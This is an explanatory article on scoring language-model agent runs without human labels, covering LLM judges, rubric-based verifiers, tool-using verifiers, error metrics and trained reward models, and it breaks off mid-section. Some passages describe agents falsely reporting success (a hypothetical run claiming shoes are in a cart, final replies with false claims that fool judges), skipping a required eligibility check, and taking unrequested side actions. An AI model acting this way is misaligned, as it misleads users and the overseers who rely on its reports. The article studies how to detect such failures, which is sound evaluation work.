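# Trajectory-level proxy rewards: evaluating language model agents without human labels

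## What is a trajectory-level proxy reward, and what does it stand in for?

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model works on a task by sending commands to software. The model reads the result of each command, chooses the next one, and eventually stops and reports to the user. Developers build such agents for customer service, programming and operating websites. Anyone who relies on an agent wants to know how often it succeeds, but this is often unknown because no person has read its runs and no program can check the results.

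A trajectory-level proxy reward is a score that stands in for this missing fact. It is based on the record of one whole run and can be a number or a pass or fail. The score usually comes from a second language model, known as a judge, but it can also come from a trained scoring model, a simulated environment or the agent's own repeated attempts. The word "reward" comes from reinforcement learning, where a system learns from numerical feedback, but people also use it when they don't train anything on the score.

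### One refund, from request to reply

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a customer support desk as a test environment. When a customer asks for a refund, the agent should verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy for the item, run an eligibility check, refund the authorised amount and write a reply. If the order does not qualify, the agent should pass the case to a human. Nothing forces the agent to follow these steps, and the refund tool will pay out even if nobody checked the order's eligibility, much as a real payment system would.

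The trajectory, or run, is the full record of what happened. Mohammadi writes it as $\tau = (g, s_0, \dots, s_{T-1}, a)$, where $g$ is the customer's goal, $a$ is the final reply, and each step $s_t$ holds a thought (the agent's stated reasoning), a tool call and an observation (whatever the tool returned). Agents that use a web browser leave the same kind of record with different observations. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) stores a screenshot and a text rendering of the page at every step.

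The true outcome is whether the run achieved the task, and it lies outside the record. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a flight-booking agent may say at the end that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

A program can sometimes check whether a run succeeded. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a language model plays a customer and the agent works on a mock shop or airline database. One customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. The shop's rules allow only the return or the exchange, and the customer will take whichever saves more money. When the conversation ends, a program tests whether the database matches the single correct end state (the bottle returned, nothing else changed) and whether the agent's messages contain the two amounts the customer asked about. The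 reward is 1 if both tests pass and 0 otherwise.

Even this measure is slightly inaccurate. Yao and colleagues concede that a pass may be necessary but not sufficient for success, since an agent could pass after issuing the return before the customer confirms it, which the shop's policy forbids. An agent can also fail despite serving the customer well. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in the benchmark's successor because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer.

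When a program can't determine whether a run succeeded, careful experts can. Six specialists reviewed the 1,302 web runs in AgentRewardBench. On the subset labelled by two people, the two agreed about success 89.3% of the time. *OSReward* (2026) describes a more laborious procedure for computer-use agents, in which three annotators label each run independently and a further review resolves disagreements.

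Some of the disagreement comes from the question annotators are asked. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) ask them whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and reasonable users differ. For example, they might disagree about whether an agent asked where a conference is taking place may leave out its secondary venue in another country. Rosset and colleagues also reviewed 30 runs that AgentRewardBench's experts had marked as successes, and counted 8 of them as failures under their own guidelines. An evaluator therefore has to define success before asking how well any score tracks it.

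A trajectory-level proxy reward is a function of the goal and the trajectory. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Autonomous Agents via Automatic Reward Modeling And Planning*, write it as $r = \mathcal{R}(x, h)$, where $x$ is the instruction and $h$ is the sequence of actions and observations. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, add that the function may not query the true outcome at scoring time, which is what makes it a proxy. The score can therefore be only a guess about anything the trajectory doesn't record.

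### Whole runs, single steps and final answers

A scorer that reads only part of a run can miss errors. In the refund example, suppose the agent skips the eligibility check on an order that happens to qualify. The customer gets the right amount and the same reply, word for word, as after a correct run. A judge that reads only the request and the reply can't tell the two runs apart, because the missing check shows up only in the agent's steps.

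Scoring each step separately differs from scoring the whole run. Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Counsel*, have judges mark every step of a run for errors, showing them only what the agent had seen up to that point. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes process reward models, which are trained to score individual steps, as useful for monitoring an agent while it works and for locating where it went wrong. Step scores alone do not determine whether the run succeeded, because an agent can recover from a bad step, and one bad step among thirty good ones can make the task fail. *Annotrace* (2026) gives an example of a run that ends in a correct answer after eight wasted search cycles and a verification that the agent's own reasoning contradicted. A label for the whole run records only the success, while step labels also record these problems.

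One can also score a whole run on how well the agent acted, which is different from scoring each step. Rosset and colleagues give every run two scores. The outcome score is a yes or no on whether the user's goal was met. The process score is the share of points the agent earned on a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached, and it forgives obstacles the agent could not control. An agent that finds the right product but can't log in because it has no password can earn full process credit even though the run failed. The refund without a check is roughly the opposite case, because the right money reached the right account but the agent didn't follow the procedure. Whether that run succeeded depends on whether following the procedure is part of the task, as it presumably is for a shop that has to answer to auditors.

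### Why the labels are missing

Expert review is slow. For *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) recruited four annotators for their experience in software engineering and debugging. They needed about two hours per run to find and verify the errors. Pisupati and colleagues report about 20 minutes for a τ-bench run and 30 for a data-science run, but their annotators only had to confirm or reject errors that a judge had already flagged. Even at 20 minutes per run, reviewing one agent's ten attempts at each of τ-bench's 115 retail tasks would take around 380 hours.

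Checking programs shift the work to before the evaluation. AppWorld, a simulated world of everyday apps for testing agents, took about 100,000 lines of code, 1,800 unit tests and 14 months to build. Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) cite these figures in *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* to explain why PayPal wanted something lighter. Each new task also needs its own definition of a correct end state. Yao and colleagues ran every retail task more than 40 times to make sure the customer's instructions allowed only one correct end state.

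The programs also have bugs. Anthropic describes a benchmark on which Opus 4.5 first scored 42%, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when it expected "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after fixes to the tasks and grading, and with a less restrictive setup for the agent.

Quinn and colleagues point out that the obvious way to test whether an order can go through in a live system is to place it, and nobody should issue refunds or alter records just to grade an agent. Reading the database afterwards is safe, but it shows only that a refund was issued. Whether the refund should have been issued depends on what the customer wanted and what the policy allowed, and for real requests nobody has written down the right answer in advance.

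### Three meanings of "without human labels"

Papers use this phrase for quite different things, and the differences matter for how far to trust a score.

In the weakest sense, "without human labels" means that nobody labels the run when it is scored. Nearly every automatic judge meets this standard, including some that were developed using labels. Quinn and colleagues wrote their judge's rubric with an optimiser that used past runs whose true outcomes a benchmark program had supplied. An expert refined Rosset and colleagues' verifier over 32 experiments by comparing it with human verdicts.

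In a stronger sense, "without human labels" means that no human labels are used to build the scorer. Chen and colleagues let a language model agent explore an environment, then ask a language model what task each run would accomplish, so that each run counts as a success at its task. They change some of the actions to produce failures and train a model to score each success above its altered version. To test the scorer, they still use benchmarks that have their own measures of success.

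In the strongest sense, "without human labels" means that no human labels were used to validate the scorer either. Mohammadi comes close to this by using a fixed script to produce correct refund runs and a program to insert one known fault into some of them, so all 400 runs have exact labels that no person assigned. However, the test covers only the six kinds of fault the program inserts, and their proportions differ from those of a working agent.

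A proxy reward can also draw on human knowledge without anyone labelling the runs. Chuang and colleagues replace the real database with a language model that infers the end state from the conversation, and a judge compares this with an expected end state specified beforehand in each scenario. The scenario therefore already contains much of what a labeller would need to know. They also checked the judge against two human experts, who agreed with it more than 90% of the time.

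### Four uses of a score

The simplest use of a proxy reward is to judge a single run, for example by checking whether a customer got the right refund. Quinn and colleagues argue that passing a failed run is much worse than failing a good one, because it certifies a broken agent, while the other mistake only leads to a retry. That seems right for a refund desk, but less so where a retry means paying twice.

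Another use is estimating a success rate, such as "this agent completes 47% of its tasks". Individual mistakes matter less here because they can cancel out. If a judge wrongly accepts eight failures and wrongly rejects eight successes, its estimate of the rate is exactly right, even though it misjudged sixteen runs.

Evaluators can also use a score to compare agents. A judge that overrates two agents equally may still rank them correctly, but a judge that is more accurate overall may not if it favours one agent's style.

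Finally, a score can be used for selection or training. Chen and colleagues have an agent attempt a task several times and keep the attempt with the highest score. Chuang and colleagues train a model to imitate only the runs that their judge passes. This is the most demanding use, because selecting for high scores also selects for any failures that receive them.

A judge can be good enough for one of these purposes and useless for another, so "is the judge accurate?" has no single answer.

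### Measuring a judge's errors

Suppose an agent makes 100 runs, experts settle the true outcomes, and a judge scores the same runs without seeing the experts' verdicts.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly succeeded | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Truly failed | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Total | 47 | 53 | 100 |

The usual measures are all calculated from these four counts. The last column below applies the same judge, with the same error rates on successes and failures, to a weaker agent that truly succeeds 10% of the time.

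| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Value | At 10% true success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity ($q_1$) | Share of true successes the judge accepts | 32/40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Specificity ($q_0$) | Share of true failures the judge rejects | 45/60 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| False positive rate | Share of true failures the judge accepts | 15/60 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Precision | Share of accepted runs that truly succeeded | 32/47 | 0.68 | 0.26 |
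| Accuracy | Share of runs the judge gets right | 77/100 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond chance | (0.77 − 0.506)/(1 − 0.506) | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Youden's J | $q_1 + q_0 - 1$ | 0.80 + 0.75 − 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Judged success rate ($p$) | Share of runs the judge accepts | 47/100 | 47% | 30.5% |

The 0.506 in the kappa row is the agreement two raters would reach by chance if one accepted a random 47% of runs and the other an independent random 40%. Youden's J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information, such as a judge that accepts everything.

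The judged rate of 47% exceeds the true rate $\theta$ of 40% because the judge accepts fifteen failures and rejects only eight successes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formula for the judged rate, $p = q_1\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta)$. The same judge is about as accurate on the weaker agent, but there the judged rate is around three times the true rate, and roughly three in four of the runs the judge accepts are failures.

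In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) prefer J for choosing between judges, mainly because it doesn't depend on how common success is among the test runs. Precision, accuracy and kappa all do, whereas J is calculated from sensitivity and specificity, each of which is measured on only one kind of run. In one of their cases, two judges search 1,000 model responses, 8.3% of which contain rule violations. Judge A finds 76% of the violations with a specificity of 0.85, and judge B finds 57% with a specificity of 0.92. B has the higher accuracy (0.90 against 0.85), but A has the higher J (0.61 against 0.49).

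Collot and colleagues have the better argument when the goal is to compare how often two models misbehave. Someone who wants a clean set of examples might still pick B for its higher precision, and Lù and colleagues lead with precision because they have in mind filtering runs for training. J also doesn't show whether a judge tends to accept failures or reject successes. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60 has the same J as one with those values swapped, but the first accepts 40% of failures and the second accepts 5%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends reporting $q_0$, $q_1$ and J together, which avoids this problem.

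Sensitivity and specificity vary less than the other measures, but they still depend on which successes and failures the judge is given. In Mohammadi's tests, a judge that read only the request and the reply rejected from none to 76% of the flawless runs, depending on the type of refund case. A different mix of cases would have changed that judge's sensitivity.

Someone also has to measure these rates on a calibration set, a small sample of runs that both the judge and humans have scored. Small samples leave the estimates uncertain. When Mohammadi told a judge to check every step, it raised no false alarms on 100 flawless runs, yet the 95% confidence interval for its false alarm rate reached 3.6%. If one run in twenty contained a fault, every alarm would be correct at the observed false alarm rate of zero, but only 55% would be correct at a rate of 3.6%.

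## How does a language model judge turn a run into a score?

The designer of a language model judge decides which parts of the run go into the model's prompt, what to ask about them and how to turn the written answer into a score. These decisions can matter as much as the choice of model. Researchers have studied them mostly with agents that operate websites and desktop software, whose runs consist largely of screenshots.

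### What the judge sees

Long runs don't fit easily into a prompt. OpenAI's browsing agent Operator often produced more than 100 screenshots for a single task, as Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) found in *An Illusion of Progress?*

In *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) mostly gave their judge the instruction, the list of actions and only the last screenshot. Adding earlier screenshots had not improved its verdicts in preliminary tests, probably because models at the time handled long inputs poorly. The last screenshot is enough when it shows the result, such as an order confirmation, but sometimes the deciding evidence is on an earlier page. Rosset and colleagues describe a run in which a user wanted the cheapest certified pre-owned Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent set the right filters but chose a car when the filtered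 results listed a cheaper one. A judge that receives only the chosen car's page can't detect this mistake.

Some judges read descriptions in place of images. In one of Pan and colleagues' designs, a vision model describes the screenshot and a text-only model gives the verdict. They withheld the user's instruction from the vision model, because including it made the model more likely to describe things the task required but the page didn't contain. In *NNetNav* (Murty, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a language model summarises what changed on the page after each action, and the judge receives only the goal and these summaries. This makes the judge's input much shorter, but the judge can't recover a price or a date that a summary left out.

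Another early design, from *WebVoyager* (2024), has lasted longer. Its judge receives the task, the agent's responses and the last $k$ screenshots, but no list of actions. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) still uses this protocol, with the last 15 screenshots, to keep its results comparable with earlier ones.

An agent's final reply can mislead the judge. Xue and colleagues found that these replies often contain false claims, which frequently led WebVoyager's judge to pass failed runs. Their own judge, WebJudge, therefore doesn't use the reply. It also doesn't use the agent's stated reasoning, which some agents, including Operator, don't reveal.

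Leaving the reply out of the judge's input can lead to wrong scores when the reply is what the user asked for. One user in Rosset and colleagues' data wanted a list of Brooklyn neighbourhood maps. The agent found the right page and collected the names, but never gave them to the user. A judge given only the pages could easily score this run as a success. Rosset and colleagues' verifier reads the reply and checks its claims against the screenshots, which seems better if the extra calls are practical.

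WebJudge also chooses its screenshots differently. The model first lists the key points of the task, such as the location and rating a restaurant must have. It then summarises each screenshot and rates its relevance to the task from 1 to 5. In the final call, the model receives the screenshots rated above a threshold, along with the task, the key points and the full list of actions. Because the number of calls grows with the length of the run, Xue and colleagues also trained a small model to do the rating, which leaves only two calls to a large model per run. In July 2026, *StructAgent* (2026) used the same design with Qwen3.5-27B, a model with downloadable weights.

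A judge can also read the page's accessibility tree, a text outline that lists each button, field and heading with its label. The tree can contain details that are hard to read in a screenshot, but adding it doesn't always help. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on office tasks and measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, which is 1 for a perfect judge. On word-processing tasks, a judge built on GPT-5 mini reached 0.72 with the tree, 0.77 with screenshots and 0.55 with both. On spreadsheets, the combination was best, at 0.92. The word-processing result rests on 24 runs, but a second model showed the same pattern.

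| Judge | What it sees of the pages | What else it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Usually the last screenshot, or a description of it | Instruction, actions |
| *WebVoyager* | The last $k$ screenshots | Instruction, agent's responses |
| Murty and colleagues | A written summary of each change | Goal |
| Xue and colleagues | The screenshots most relevant to the task | Instruction, key points, actions |
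| Rosset and colleagues | The screenshots most relevant to each criterion | Instruction, rubric, actions, final reply |

### What the judge is asked

The simplest question to ask the judge is whether the agent completed the task. The evaluator records a yes as 1 and a no as 0. Pan and colleagues prompt the judge to write out its reasoning before giving its verdict.

A judge can also give a grade. One of the simpler judges that Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested in *VeriCUA* rates a run from 1 to 5 in a single call, and they count 4 or more as a success. Raising the cut-off lets fewer failures through but also rejects more good runs.

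To score a run step by step, Pan and colleagues ask the judge about every action. An action that completes the task gets 1, one that makes progress gets zero or a small positive number, and one that contributes nothing gets a negative number. This takes one call to the judge per step, instead of one call for the whole run.

A judge that is asked only a single question may also miss part of what the user asked for. If a request has six conditions, the judge may check five and pass the run. Key points and rubrics make the judge consider each condition in turn, but any mistake in the list carries over into the score.

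Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt. When Xue and colleagues ran WebJudge three times, the success rates it gave six agents had an average standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. An evaluator can reduce this noise by running the judge several times and taking the average or majority answer, but this doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistake every time. When Sun and colleagues ran the 1-to-5 judge ten times on each trajectory, its accuracy on a set of hard cases rose only from 57.4% to 58.5%.

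### The Universal Verifier: writing the rubric

In April 2026 Rosset and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, published a much more elaborate judge called the Universal Verifier. It has about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts, and splits the judgement into many small questions. The first call writes a rubric. Rosset and colleagues attribute roughly half of their gains in agreement with human labels to better rubrics alone, and describe several faults in their early rubrics.

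One fault was that rubrics included criteria the user had not requested. For example, a user wanted a live music event in Nashville from the ticket site Eventbrite, and then songs by the performers on Spotify. An early rubric also gave points for ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs. Rosset and colleagues count a process score of 0.8 or more as a success, so the agent failed with 5 of 9 points under this rubric and passed with 5 of 6 under the improved one. The verifier's instructions now limit the rubric to what the task requires.

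Another was cascading penalties, where an agent loses points several times for one mistake. One agent had to list the members of the bands NSYNC and Backstreet Boys and find the net worth of the member with the longest surname. It picked Timberlake, although Kirkpatrick is longer. A poorly designed rubric would deduct points for the wrong name and again for the wrong person's net worth. The Universal Verifier penalises only the first error, because it judges each criterion by what the agent had reason to believe at that point. The user still receives the wrong answer, so the outcome still counts as a failure.

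Early versions also wrote the rubric and scored the run against it in the same call. The model then tended to choose criteria that matched what the agent had done, or lenient ones that the agent was sure to meet. In the finished system, the call that writes the rubric receives only the task.

A rubric can also test something close to the request but different from it. When Rosset and colleagues had an AI coding agent improve the verifier's prompts, the agent added a rule against this. If the user asks how many people work remotely, for instance, the rubric shouldn't reward a count of remote job postings.

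Sometimes nobody knows whether a criterion applies until the agent has tried the task. For example, one user asked what a window seat would cost on a direct AirAsia flight from Singapore to Langkawi on given dates, and wanted to be told if there were no flights. The rubric gave 2 points for searching correctly, 7 for finding out whether direct flights existed and 4 for reporting the seat price. It marked the last criterion as applying only if there was a flight.

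In symbols, the process score is

$$P = \frac{\sum_{k \in A} e_k}{\sum_{k \in A} m_k}$$

$A$ is the set of criteria that apply, $e_k$ is the number of points the agent earned on criterion $k$, and $m_k is the most it could have earned. In the AirAsia run, there were flights, so all three criteria applied. The agent earned 2, 7 and 1 points, for a score of 10/13, or 0.77. If there had been no flights, the third criterion would have dropped out of both sums, and the same work on the first two would have scored 9/9. Keeping the third criterion would have lowered that score to 9/13, because the agent couldn't have reported a price that didn't exist.

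### The Universal Verifier: checking the evidence

The verifier first scores the rubric using only the text of the agent's actions and claims, then scores it again with the screenshots. Rosset and colleagues found that a model that can see the screenshots sometimes supplies support that the agent's claim lacked. Scoring both ways reveals the claims on which the two passes disagree.

Next, the verifier rates every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion. It makes one call per screenshot and produces a table with a row for each screenshot and a column for each criterion. In a run where the agent had to find the face wash that *GQ* or *Men's Health* rated best and buy it on Amazon, the tenth screenshot scored 10 for identifying the product and 0 for buying it. The last screenshot scored 10 for buying it.

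For each criterion, the verifier keeps only the few most relevant screenshots. When scores are tied, it chooses later ones because they are more likely to show the final state. Selecting screenshots separately for each criterion is the main difference from WebJudge, which rates each screenshot once for the task as a whole. If a task has one hard requirement and several easy ones, the screenshots WebJudge selects could all be about the easy ones.

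Further calls then extract what each selected screenshot shows about its criterion. The verifier uses these findings to decide which conditional criteria apply and to correct false assumptions in the rubric. It then rescores the whole rubric, relying on the screenshots wherever they contradict the agent's claims.

An agent loses points for three kinds of unsupported claim. The first contradicts the evidence. For example, one agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a benchmark score by 6.2%, but the abstract it had opened gave 2.8%. The second has no evidence at all, such as a price that appears on no page. The third rests on too little evidence, such as naming the best team in ice hockey's Western Conference after checking only one of the two divisions. However, an agent can correctly conclude that a business offers no online booking if none of the business's pages mention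 it.

A rubric can't list everything an agent might do wrong, so a separate pass checks for side effects the user didn't request. For example, one user wanted to compare the shipping options for a coolant sensor at two shops, and the agent put the sensor in a shopping cart, which no criterion covered. The verifier lowers the process score in proportion to how serious such actions are, and almost always counts the outcome as a failure.

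The verifier decides the outcome only after this, judging as a reasonable user would. It is meant to focus on what the user mainly wanted and ignore small discrepancies such as rounding $5.95 to $6. An agent also counts as successful if it correctly stops before a payment or another step that needs the user's permission, even if the request was to buy something. The verifier's success rate can therefore include purchases that were never made, which is reasonable for testing but not what a shopper would expect.

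The last step locates each failure in the run and assigns it a type. To reduce noise, the verifier can repeat the rescoring, side-effect and outcome steps, then take the median process score and the majority outcome. Without repetition, scoring a typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65 model calls: 3 for the rubric and first scoring, 47 for rating screenshots, 10 for extracting evidence and 5 for the remaining steps. Many of these calls run in parallel. In Rosset and colleagues' tests, the verifier rarely passed a run that human annotators had failed.

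### An agent at a login wall

The two scores differ most when something outside the agent's control stops it. Suppose a user asks the agent to put a particular pair of running shoes, in black and size 42, in the cart at a named shop. The agent finds the shoes and selects the colour and size. When it clicks "add to cart", the shop requires a login, and the user hasn't supplied a password. In run A, the agent stops and reports the problem. In run B, it takes the same actions but tells the user that the shoes are in the cart.

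The rubric and points below are made up for illustration, but they follow Rosset and colleagues' rules.

| Criterion | Points | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the requested shoes at the named shop | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Select black and size 42 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Add them to the cart, or report what prevented it | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Process score | | 10/10 = 1.0 | 6/10 = 0.6 |
| Outcome | | Failure | Failure |

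Both outcomes are failures because the cart is empty. A measure of how often users get what they ask for should count both as failures. But an outcome score alone gives a developer no reason to prefer an honest agent to one that makes things up. It also doesn't distinguish run A, which needed only a password, from run B, which shows a fault in the agent.

The process score depends on which failures count as the agent's fault. Rosset and colleagues excuse failures caused by login walls without credentials, CAPTCHAs (tests meant to keep programs out), sold-out products and searches with no matching result. They don't excuse an agent that gives up after one failed attempt or ignores a filter it could have used. Run A would deserve fewer points if the shop had offered a guest checkout that the agent overlooked, and the judge has to work out from the screenshots whether it did. Human annotators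 also agreed less often about process than about outcome, which suggests that people find fault hard to judge too.

### Judges that gather their own evidence

All the judges so far use only the record of the run. If an agent edits a document and the last screenshot shows the new text, the record may not reveal whether the agent saved the file, in which case reading it more carefully wouldn't help.

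*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) formally distinguishes passive judges from agentic ones. A passive judge computes its verdict as $\hat{y} = J(x, C)$, where $x$ is the run and $C$ is whatever else the evaluator supplied, such as a rubric. At each step $t$, an agentic judge uses the information it has so far, $s_t$, to choose a check $a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)$, such as opening a file, querying a database or searching the web. The check returns an observation $o_t = \Omega(a_t)$, and the judge updates its information to $s_{t+1} = u(s_t, a_t, o_t)$. After the last check, it gives the verdict $\hat{y} = g(s_T)$.

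You et al. define the term broadly enough to include fixed sequences of targeted checks, so the Universal Verifier would arguably qualify even though it uses only the record. The more important difference between judges is whether they can obtain evidence that the record lacks.

Such evidence can be about the outside world as well as the agent's work. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asked for the release date of the latest version of a technical report, and the agent answered 9 August 2025. A passive judge replied that it couldn't confirm the date. A judge with a web browser opened the report's page, found 19 September 2025 and rejected the answer.

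Shi and colleagues built AJ-Bench to measure how much this ability helps. It contains 155 tasks and 516 labelled runs covering web research, work with files and databases, and office software. For the last two, they replay the agent's recorded actions in a fresh copy of the environment to recreate the final state, which the judge can then inspect with tools. For web research, the judge uses the live web.

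Access to tools improved both models tested as judges. GPT-5 mini's average F1 rose from 0.59 without tools to 0.72 with them, and that of DeepSeek-V3.2, a model with downloadable weights, rose from 0.64 to 0.77. GPT-5 mini gained 0.31 on presentations and 0.24 on word processing, but only 0.02 on databases.

Several details make these figures less impressive. On a set with equal numbers of successes and failures, a judge that accepts every run gets an F1 of 0.67, so 0.72 is a modest score. A stronger passive judge can also match a weaker one with tools. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.75 without tools, better than GPT-5 mini with tools and slightly worse than DeepSeek. In one small part of the benchmark (27 runs), six language models set the labels by majority vote, so the test there partly measures agreement with other judges.

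Letting the judge make more checks improved its judgments more reliably than having it reason longer. In the four kinds of task where Shi and colleagues varied the limit on DeepSeek's interactions with the environment, its scores rose with the limit, especially over the first few interactions. Raising GPT-5 mini's reasoning effort from low to medium increased its average F1 from 0.72 to 0.76, but at high effort it fell to 0.74. DeepSeek did no better when it reasoned at length before answering.

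Tools should help less when the judge already has what it needs. You et al. compared five agentic judges on benchmarks that mainly test whether a judge can pick the best of several responses, and found uneven gains.

### VeriCUA

VeriCUA, which Sun and colleagues at Google and the University of Hong Kong published in October 2026, is a more developed judge of this kind. It can examine either a recording or the machine the agent has just used.

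VeriCUA inspects the environment before it writes the rubric. On a phone, it lists the relevant apps, folders and database layouts. Without this information, a check for a saved note may search the wrong folder, because the request doesn't include where the app stores notes. But inspecting the environment first departs from Rosset and colleagues' rule that the rubric's author should see only the task. Sun and colleagues try to keep the rubric from adapting to the run by requiring every mandatory criterion to follow from the instruction. The verifier may use what it has seen only to interpret the request and find the evidence. This safeguard seems weaker for recordings, where the first inspection includes the agent's own steps.

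The verifier then chooses its checks one at a time, focusing on criteria that are still unresolved. It can take a new screenshot, enlarge part of an old one, read a file or query a database. It can run only read-only commands, because changing the machine could destroy the evidence.

VeriCUA also separates the agent's assertions from other evidence. It treats the agent's report that it saved the note as an assertion, and does the same with a screenshot taken before the action in question. The judge can use assertions to decide where to look, but it needs other evidence, such as a file read or a database query, to count a criterion as satisfied.

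Fixed rules then turn the findings into a verdict. When VeriCUA examines a machine, it marks a criterion as met if at least one check finds lasting evidence for it, such as a stored file, and as unmet if two separate checks contradict it. Otherwise the criterion is unknown. The run succeeds if every mandatory criterion is met and fails if any is unmet. If some are unknown and none is unmet, the verifier abstains.

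In one run, a user had asked for one video, but the agent recorded three clips and reported success. A judge that read the final screenshot passed the run, as did a checking program that a language model had written for the task. VeriCUA found the extra clips by comparing the phone's stored media with a record from before the run. In another run, both simpler methods rejected a playlist that the agent had queued correctly, while VeriCUA passed the run after confirming the order in the music app's database.

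Sun and colleagues compared the three methods on phone apps (AndroidWorld), desktop software (OSWorld) and scientific programs (ScienceBoard), using the benchmarks' own checking programs as the reference. All three methods used the same underlying model. In the first three columns of figures, which show accuracy, an abstention counts as a verdict of failure.

| Environment | Screenshot judge | Generated program | VeriCUA | Share VeriCUA decided | Accuracy on those |
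|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 78.4% | 82.4% | 90.5% | 82% | 95.1% |
| OSWorld | 73.4% | 75.9% | 79.5% | 78% | 88.7% |
| ScienceBoard | 71.6% | 76.9% | 86.4% | 70% | 91.6% |

Counting abstentions as failures makes a cautious judge look more accurate when most runs fail. On ScienceBoard the agent succeeded only 23.7% of the time, so rejecting every run would have been 76.3% accurate, better than the screenshot judge and about as good as the generated program. VeriCUA is clearly more accurate than that. The last column is harder to interpret because the decided runs may be the easier ones. The reference is also imperfect. Sun and colleagues estimate that about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 false positives on OSWorld were successes that the benchmark's program had wrongly rejected.

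Letting the judge abstain works better for collecting training data than for measuring a success rate. Someone who collects good runs for training can discard the undecided ones, but leaving 30% of the runs out of a success rate may change it, and counting them as failures lowers it if any of them succeeded.

VeriCUA can decide more runs when it has access to stored data. When Sun and colleagues tested it on AndroidWorld, it decided 45% of runs using only the visible interface and 82% when it could also read files and databases. In both cases, it wrongly judged three of the 41 failed runs successful.

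With only a recording to examine, VeriCUA can't check anything the recording left out. It searches the recording up to three times for evidence for and against success. If the evidence is still inconclusive, it uses the verdict of an ordinary judge that read the run once, which happened on 23% of the WebArena web tasks. The search can still find evidence that a single reading misses. In one phone task, it found a map, 18 steps before the end, that showed a closer park than the one the agent had chosen. Two of three simpler judges had passed the run.

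VeriCUA's search is expensive on recorded runs. On OSReward, the human-labelled collection of computer-use runs, it used 345,000 to 378,000 tokens (the word fragments that providers bill for) per run, while three simpler judges together used about 35,000. VeriCUA built on Gemini 3 Flash was right on 87.2% of these runs, and a single call to the same model was right on 87.0%. VeriCUA did much better on the hard cases, with 70.4% against 57.0%, so it must have done worse than the single call on the rest. A single call to the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 reached 69.7% on the hard cases and 89.7% overall, so for recordings a better model may be a simpler way to improve accuracy than a longer search. On a live machine, the search used only about 39,000 tokens and took 97 seconds per run, and it gathered evidence that even a stronger model could not get from the recording.

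VeriCUA is prompted to check the final state and ignore how the agent reached it, so it could pass the refund from the earlier example in which the agent skipped the eligibility check. An evaluator who cares about procedure would need to add a process score.

It also needs an environment it can inspect. For the AndroidWorld tests, Sun and colleagues ran a simulated phone with full access to its storage and saved its state after each run, so that several checks could start from the same point. Shi and colleagues kept only office tasks that ended in the same state each time they repeated the actions. Real services rarely allow this. A shop can give a judge read-only access to its order database, but an outsider who tests an agent on the shop's website has only the recording of the run.

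## Can the reward come from a trained model or from the agent's own outputs?

A judge has to read every run, and the more thorough judges make dozens of model calls per run. Some proxy rewards need neither a judge's verdict nor a rubric. A developer can train a model to score runs, compare the probabilities that two versions of a language model give to the agent's actions, or have the agent attempt a task many times and see which result is most common. Errors in these rewards come from the training data, from the language model's earlier training, or from mistakes the agent keeps repeating.

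### Training a reward model on synthetic runs

A reward model is usually a language model altered to output a number instead of text. Training one requires examples of good and bad runs, and labelling them by hand would bring back the human work that proxy rewards are meant to avoid. Chen and colleagues avoided this in early 2025 with ARMAP, the method mentioned earlier, in which a language model writes a task to fit each recorded run.

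Suppose an agent exploring a shopping site bought a blue cotton shirt in medium for $18. The language model might write the instruction "buy a blue cotton shirt, size medium, for less than $20". A run that buys the shirt in large could serve as the failing example. These labels take little effort to produce because describing what a run did is much easier than completing a task set in advance.

The reward model then learns from the two runs as a pair. With $x$ for the task, $h^+$ for the successful run and $h^-$ for the failed one, the usual loss for such pairs is

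$$L = -\log \sigma\big(R(x, h^+) - R(x, h^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

If the model scores the good run 1.2 and the bad run 0.2, then $\sigma(1) = 0.73$ and the loss is 0.31. With the scores swapped, the loss is 1.31, and training adjusts the model to make such cases rarer. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so a score of 1.2 has no meaning alone, and an evaluator who wants a pass or fail has to get a cut-off elsewhere.

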